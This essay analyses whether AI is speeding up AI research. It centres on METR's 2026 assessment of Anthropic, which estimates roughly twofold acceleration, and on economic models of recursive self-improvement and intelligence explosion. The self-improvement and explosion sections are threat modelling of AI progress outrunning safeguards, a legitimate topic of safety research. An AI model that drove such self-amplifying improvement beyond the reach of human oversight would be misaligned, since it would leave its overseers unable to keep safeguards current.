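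The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount the 12x figure, but it doesn't account for all of it. If the staff overrated AI by the same factor of 1.5, the true figure would still be 8x. Their error could be much larger, though, since nobody at Anthropic has recently done the same work without AI for comparison.

The question is also vague. Someone who says "12 times as productive" may only mean that they produce 12 times as much of whatever AI is good at producing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and offers a stricter definition. A company has a fourfold speed-up of labour if it would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post expresses strong doubt that Anthropic's AI was that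 useful.

Much of that extra output might not exist without AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If they used to try their best ideas first, the additional ones are probably worth less on average.

Anthropic also has a measure that doesn't rely on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

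Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, argued in July that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. He reasons that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double. A researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and now spends none, could do twice as much of everything else and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers have found ways to use extra code in place of other work. If code and other work had equal weight and the amount of other work stayed the same, research output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

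The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, which is doubtful when a model can produce a thousand lines in a minute. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right that output per researcher has more than doubled, the rate at which models improve may have risen much less.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure that rate directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a frontier company's progress.

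From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, surveys, and the company's spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

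METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and some team members disagreed with the conclusion altogether.

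Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi. METR explains such forecasts with reasoning similar to the arithmetic above. Because returns diminish and progress depends heavily on compute, a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else.

### How the estimate of 1.9x came about

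The public part of the case uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day it became available to most employees in place of a launch date.

After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, the later trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress per year as it had previously made in two.

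Scores from three unreleased Anthropic models make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump at Mythos. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Their scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7x, the figure in the system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Reasonable alternative assumptions gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most fitted the data about equally well. Epoch AI's index depends on its formula in the same way, and this matters more as models approach the maximum scores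 on existing benchmarks, which Anthropic's increasingly do.

| Analysis | Rate since the change, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9x (1.5x–2.8x) |
| METR with other assumptions | 1.1x–2.9x |
| METR with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay's jump and steeper line | 1.63x |

The figure is lower when METR includes other companies' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x exaggerates the change, or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Readers can't tell from what METR could publish which explanation is right.

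The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a LessWrong user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. A one-off jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the points well. The user also suspects that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are variants of models Anthropic released, because their dates match. If so, the chart has fewer independent points after the break than it seems to. METR's argument against a jump alone would still hold, but the line through the recent points could easily be too steep.

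### A late start

A more serious objection concerns the years before the break. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments started by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that Anthropic may simply have gone through later what other AI companies went through in 2024.

The best public models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. According to nostalgebraist, nearly all of that speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's didn't begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speed-ups, so there is no clear reason to credit agents with Anthropic's.

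This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4x when other developers are included. It also fits OpenAI's internal index, which has risen only slightly faster than the public trend since August 2025, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents very heavily. If agents alone could double the pace of progress, we would expect a larger speedup at OpenAI.

On the other hand, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. The company could have started using reinforcement learning at a large scale only later, which would explain the delay. METR saw the internal figures on reinforcement learning that could settle this and still attributed the current pace mostly to AI, but it also lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate could be too high. I think the objection is a strong reason to doubt the size of AI's contribution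 and a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic sped up.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. Steady exponential growth in compute would have kept the AECI on a straight line, so compute could have bent it upwards only by growing faster, and METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas. METR's conclusion covers only training compute, so more chips for experiments could still have helped researchers find better methods.

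Having more researchers could also explain the speed-up. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, based on interviews, surveys, internal data and other possible causes, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but answers from people who report a 12-fold personal gain would probably have been consistent with several other estimates too.

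METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The timing supports the first claim. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development as late as February 2026, four months after the faster trend began. AI could have helped before then without leading the work, but it seems unlikely to have doubled the pace.

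The second half is harder to reconcile with the chart. If AI's contribution grew greatly during 2026 and the other causes kept working, progress should have kept accelerating after October 2025, but a single steeper line fits reasonably well. Perhaps the other causes weakened as AI's contribution grew, or a year of scores is too short and noisy to show the acceleration. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further, and lists them among the reasons its estimate might be too low.

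The people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. This agrees with the evidence from OpenAI, where people still supply nearly all the central ideas.

The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to vaguer ones. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of their study that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. The estimate could be too high or too low, since METR notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

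### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. METR's table of missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

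Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also choosing which evidence about its own pace the public could see, shortly before it planned to sell shares.

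Outsiders have enough of the AECI scores to redraw the chart and argue about the slope, as dprkay did. They have much less evidence for checking the 80% figure, because that judgement depends on the internal measures. METR says that even the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might have improved the debate without settling it.

Anthropic also withdrew one part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That part was meant to check how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

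### Anthropic's own estimates

METR has criticized two of Anthropic's published statements about acceleration. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had shown it. The staff survey behind it was small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration short of full automation, which METR now thinks Anthropic may be experiencing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the February report relied on evidence that outsiders could not see.

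The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

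The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Because this is a lower bound, it is consistent with a figure near two, but a reader who remembered only the 1.5 would not have expected the higher figure in November.

Anthropic and METR appear to disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to the same research without it, while METR's headline compares progress now with progress in the past. If models improve twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI they would still improve 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), so METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could both be true. At the upper end of METR's range, a threefold acceleration, AI's factor would be about 2.1 if its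 share were the same.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had by then reached the "dramatic acceleration" its policy describes. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis and its position on the policy.

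### Bottlenecks in the next 12 months

METR also considered whether limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data would hold Anthropic back over the following year. It saw no evidence that any of them would be a significant bottleneck.

Some news reports presented this as a finding that no bottlenecks exist, which is a stronger claim than METR made. Over eleven weeks, METR changed its understanding of the different limits several times as more detailed information arrived. It is not confident in the current version and might well have revised it again with more time. Anthropic redacted the details, so other researchers can't check whether METR missed a limit.

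Progress could also continue without accelerating further, because Anthropic could have enough chips and data to keep improving its models at the present rate but not enough to double that rate again. METR still sees a significant risk of further acceleration, because it found neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns.

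## Whether self-improvement could sustain itself

METR's warning about further acceleration resembles an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

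Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good but don't accept the word "unquestionably". A better machine can do research faster, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find than the earlier ones. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research speed outweighs the added difficulty.

### A model of Good's argument

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so better algorithms are the only source of progress. Suppose also that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the research those chips can do, for example because they can run twice as many AI researchers.

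The outcome then depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of cumulative effort produces. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes two doublings of all the effort made so far, a 4-fold increase. If r is 2, it takes half a doubling, a 1.4-fold increase. In general the increase is 2^(1/r), and each doubling of efficiency needs that many times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

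2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | about 510 years |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| r = 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | about 20 months |

If r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. Algorithms can't improve without limit, so something outside the formula would stop the process before then.

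If capability rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency, its curve over time depends on r. With r at 0.5 the curve is logarithmic, with three steps in the first 42 months and a fourth only after 90 months. With r at 1 it is a straight line, and with r at 2 it bends upwards. All three cases assume the same logarithmic returns to effective compute, so an explosion is possible even with the poor returns that Ord describes, but the feedback that Good describes doesn't guarantee one.

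In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call accelerating self-improvement a "software intelligence explosion". They worry about it because a shortage of chips would not protect against it, and safeguards adequate for one level of technology could quickly become inadequate.

### How large r might be

When research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow about 3-fold a year, which puts r at about 1, on the boundary. Neither estimate is accurate enough to show which side of the boundary r is on. The table gives r for several published estimates of efficiency growth.

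| Efficiency growth per year | r if effort grows 2x a year | r if effort grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5x | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Staff numbers at frontier companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The right-hand column is therefore probably more accurate for companies that spend heavily on experiments. Even in that column, r ranges from 0.8 to 2.1, a range that includes both a slowdown and an explosion.

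Research effort has also become harder to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If all of that compute counted as research effort, effort would be growing much faster than before, and an r calculated from 2026 data would be lower unless efficiency growth had sped up to match. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out of their estimate, partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024 and partly because companies don't publish how much they spend on each input.

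Older studies address the slightly different question of what happens to progress when the number of researchers stays the same. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady growth has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report similar results from studies of software by Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025).

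That finding doesn't mean r is below 1. Even with r at 2, a fixed workforce's progress would slow, with each doubling taking 1.4 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates in the model only because the workforce doubles too. So even if ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, an explosion can still follow if AI adds researchers fast enough.

### Multiplying the links

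The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with separate links that researchers could in principle measure. More research effort raises efficiency, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities gives the overall strength of the loop, or its gain.

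If the gain is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. With r at 0.5, AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress, while a strong enough feedback loop could accelerate progress even if people still did some of the work.

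Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. If r is 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no net help. For the newer model, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

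At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort about 1.5-fold, and the loop's gain is a little under 0.6. On fixed hardware, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last. If the first took 6 months, the second would take 8 and the next nearly 11.

The conclusion depends on r. If r were 2, the threshold would be just under 8% a point, and the same 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it measures researchers' output rather than total research effort, which also depends on chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the effort, and the return falls to about 4% a point, below both thresholds. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seems more likely right than wrong, but it rests on a ratio of two rough growth rates and an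 opinion survey.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and a company keeps hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Each 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency that the new people and chips produce eventually brings another 0.5% through better AI, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In the long run, algorithmic progress would be twice as fast as without the loop. Unlike an explosion, though, this progress would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

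### What METR's findings change

METR published its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic seven weeks after this calculation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses that estimate to infer how much help researchers are getting. She had no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of that speedup AI caused. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, AI must have multiplied labour by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9.

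She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. A single jump in labour would speed up research only for a while, so AI would have to multiply labour by more and more to hold the new pace.

Cotra notes that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match offers limited reassurance because small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot. The table shows the results of her first two steps across the range METR considered plausible, assuming that compute grew 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold before the acceleration, and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

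| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x as fast | 1.7x | 3x |
| 2x as fast | 3.5x | 12x |
| 3x as fast | 5.9x | 35x |

So METR's findings are compatible with AI multiplying Anthropic's research labour by a factor of about 3 to 35, or by less if hiring or extra experiments also contributed.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the findings strongly support the conclusion that full automation of AI research will come sooner. He raises his estimate only moderately on a separate question, whether progress will keep accelerating after automation even with compute held fixed.

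Davidson now thinks the link from capability to research labour is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the ECI went with a large rise in labour. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the link from research effort to progress. If models improved faster without much extra effort, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning was so fruitful. In a revised version six days later, he said explicitly that he was taking METR's report at face value.

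The polls give little evidence that each index point of AI capability now adds more to productivity than it used to. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x productivity gain in April 2026 and a 12x gain in October. At the recent pace of about 29 index points a year, models improved by roughly 15 points between the two surveys. Tripling over 15 points is about 8% a point, no higher than the earlier 9%. On these figures, help from AI grew faster in 2026 because models gained points faster, while each point added about as much as before. Both surveys are too imprecise to put much weight on the comparison, but it suggests that a higher productivity figure need not mean a larger gain per point.

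### Compute for experiments

The most common objection to an explosion on fixed hardware is that AI researchers would run out of chips to test their ideas. Experiments already take most of the chips used in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, adding more of one input eventually achieves almost nothing without more of the other. The table shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied labour while compute for experiments stayed fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally at the start.

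| Elasticity of substitution | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3x | 30x | 266x |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million AI researchers would be hardly more useful than ten times the present staff.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the mix of labour and compute changed with their relative prices. Labour and compute came out as substitutes in the basic version of their model, but as complements in a version that allows for the growing size of frontier models.

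The disagreement is about what counts as an experiment. Laboratories have far more chips than they used to, so they can run many more experiments of a fixed size. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the extra chips allow few additional experiments, and compute is much scarcer than it seems. Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth, and the data could not settle it because they cover only four companies and the figures are partly guesses.

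METR's findings provide some new evidence. Davidson argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without compute limiting it, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the objection. The table supports him if AI labour caused the speed-up. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic research, which is less than the 2.5- to 3-fold increase Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress. But Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. And as Davidson says, a bottleneck that begins to bind somewhat later was always more plausible, and a doubling is little evidence for or against one.

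Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithms help only in ever larger training runs. If this holds, fixed hardware would be a further obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because growing budgets gave them a reason to look. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs. This is plausible, since university laboratories already look for such methods to some extent, but nobody has shown that equally good methods exist at small scale.

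A company could test the compute objection directly by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Tasks that stay human

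A similar limit applies within research labour, where faster coding soon stops helping if people still have to do the rest of the work. In his July 2026 note for METR, Kwa applies this to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. If code and other research work are strong complements, more code adds little without more of the other work, so engineers would have produced eight times as much only if coding had become far faster. He calculates that it would have to be at least 23 times as fast. Most of the benefit would then come from the time researchers could spend on other work.

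A speed-up of that size can't happen twice, because once researchers spend almost no time on coding, making coding another 23 times as fast saves very little. The next gain has to come from the work that AI does badly.

Cotra's estimate covers all of a researcher's work, which makes it a much stronger claim. A tenfold gain would be as if every researcher had ten days to think, read and write for every calendar day. She warns against picturing it as a team of ten assistants, because ten people don't do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one.

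People still do much of the most important work, but there are signs that their share is shrinking. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with about half the time for models from 2025. In an earlier study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, judges rated AI's research ideas favourably compared with people's. But another study found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI attempted autonomous research.

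Choosing well between options at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project, so the 64% doesn't contradict the poor results of Kirgis and colleagues' agents. But if AI keeps getting better at such choices, the limit set by human work will loosen. That limit would be permanent only if AI never took over some essential part of research, and none of these studies identifies such a part.

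### Narrow progress and growth spurts

AI may also get very good at the parts of research where results can be clearly scored, but lag at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research to sustain an acceleration.

Progress in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate for years with only modest effects on most people's work. Long-standing problems in mathematics might be solved one after another while AI remained mediocre at running a business or judging a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might spread if a system searching only for better benchmark scores came across a method for learning from very few examples,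 which would be useful almost everywhere.

Even a narrow acceleration may not last. Suppose training has two stages, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that stage ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that stage needed no compute, the gain would be only 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other stage.

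Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A kernel that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. AI has helped most visibly with kernels and similar code, where checking a result takes little compute. New model designs have much more room to improve, but testing them takes a lot of compute.

A METR experiment on the NanoGPT race shows what such a stall might look like. Tom Cunningham and others gave an agent increasing amounts of money to speed up the training program. Its first speedups cost little, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Judging by interviews, human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham compares the agents to apple-pickers who quickly strip the low branches.

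The agent's curve came from a single run and shows the limits of one model. Newer models might find harder improvements, as GPT-6.2 Astra's much better NanoGPT result suggests. But spending more on the same model would not be enough, because self-improvement could sustain itself only if each new model found enough new improvements to produce the next one.

Data could have the same effect. If most of the past gains came from better training text, as Millidge argues, automated research helps only as far as AI can supply better data. Filtering web pages probably gives a one-off gain. But developers are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help with that.

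### Gain, hardness and delay

None of the calculations so far includes the time it takes to turn a research result into a new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds it to a model with a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. The model has four main quantities:

- gain, how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research
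- closure, the fraction of that gain left after testing, review and integration into the next model
- hardness, how much productivity falls because the remaining problems are more difficult
- delay, the time before an improvement returns as a better AI researcher

Burtsev multiplies gain by closure and divides by hardness to get a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, improvements shrink with each cycle.

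Suppose that one step in capability could make research 10% more productive, that 60% of that gain is realized, and that the step also makes further progress 5% harder. The reproduction number is then 6/5, or 1.2. If human reviewers can't keep up and only 40% of the gain is realized, it falls to 0.8, even though the AI is just as capable. Closure can be high with people in the loop if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's results fail their tests.

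In this model, more money and chips speed up research without changing the reproduction number, because a company's gains from the feedback and its encounters with harder problems speed up equally. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the feedback is self-amplifying, and slow progress doesn't rule it out, because the effect is hard to see at first. Burtsev would look for it by measuring gain and hardness over several generations of models, but no public data yet allows this.

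Delay doesn't affect whether improvements amplify, but it limits how fast they do. However many chips a company has, an initial advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle, for example by improving models in smaller steps rather than training each one from scratch.

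Amplification can also end without intervention. In one version of the model, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach, and hardness is 2 / (1 − capability). If gain after losses stays at 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 at a capability of 0.6, and keeps falling. Progress continues past that point but is no longer self-sustaining. A major discovery could move the limit. The numbers are illustrative, and Burtsev presents the scenarios as demonstrations of a mechanism rather than forecasts.

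The model also covers several companies that learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the combined figure is 1.1, so together they could. Published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs carry improvements between companies. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to prevent this kind of transfer.

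### Revenue as another loop

Real companies can add to their stock of chips. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the research loop. If research contributed a gain of 0.6 and all the routes through revenue contributed 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and progress could keep accelerating even though neither part would be enough by itself.

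This loop already operates inside AI companies, but nobody has a good estimate of its strength. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about 3-fold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending, so spending depends on investors' expectations as well as revenue. The effect in the wider economy looks small so far. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

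The revenue loop is also slow, because data centres take time to build and opponents can block them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Improving algorithms doesn't require planning permission, which is one reason people worry more about the loop through algorithms.

### Forecasts

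Published forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The table lists them by date.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters surveyed by METR | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| February 2026 | Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
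| November 2026 | Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| November 2026 | Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds |

(Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

METR says Kwa's forecast comes from a simple eight-parameter model, based on a more complicated one from the AI Futures Project. The forecast predates most of the 2026 evidence. thezvi quotes Todd's forecast, which extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, the share reaches 100% very soon, but the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to Claude.

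Cotra calls her figure a naive extrapolation. It assumes that each speed-up in research produces another, so it depends on the gain that Cunningham and colleagues could not find in data from before the summer. She still thinks METR's results point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. thezvi, who expects fast progress, puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

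Naam's figures for real work at Google and OpenAI are a reason to be cautious about any forecast based on benchmark scores. If agents' success on real tasks is growing more slowly than their scores, each index point adds less to research than the benchmarks would imply, and the loop's gain is lower. However, his evidence for slow growth is not very firm.

Davidson thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before METR's report but still "far from inevitable", mostly because compute bottlenecks could appear. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They consider the product of their elasticities arguably the most important thing to track. AI companies already have most of the missing figures needed to calculate it, such as spending on staff, experiments and internal AI use.
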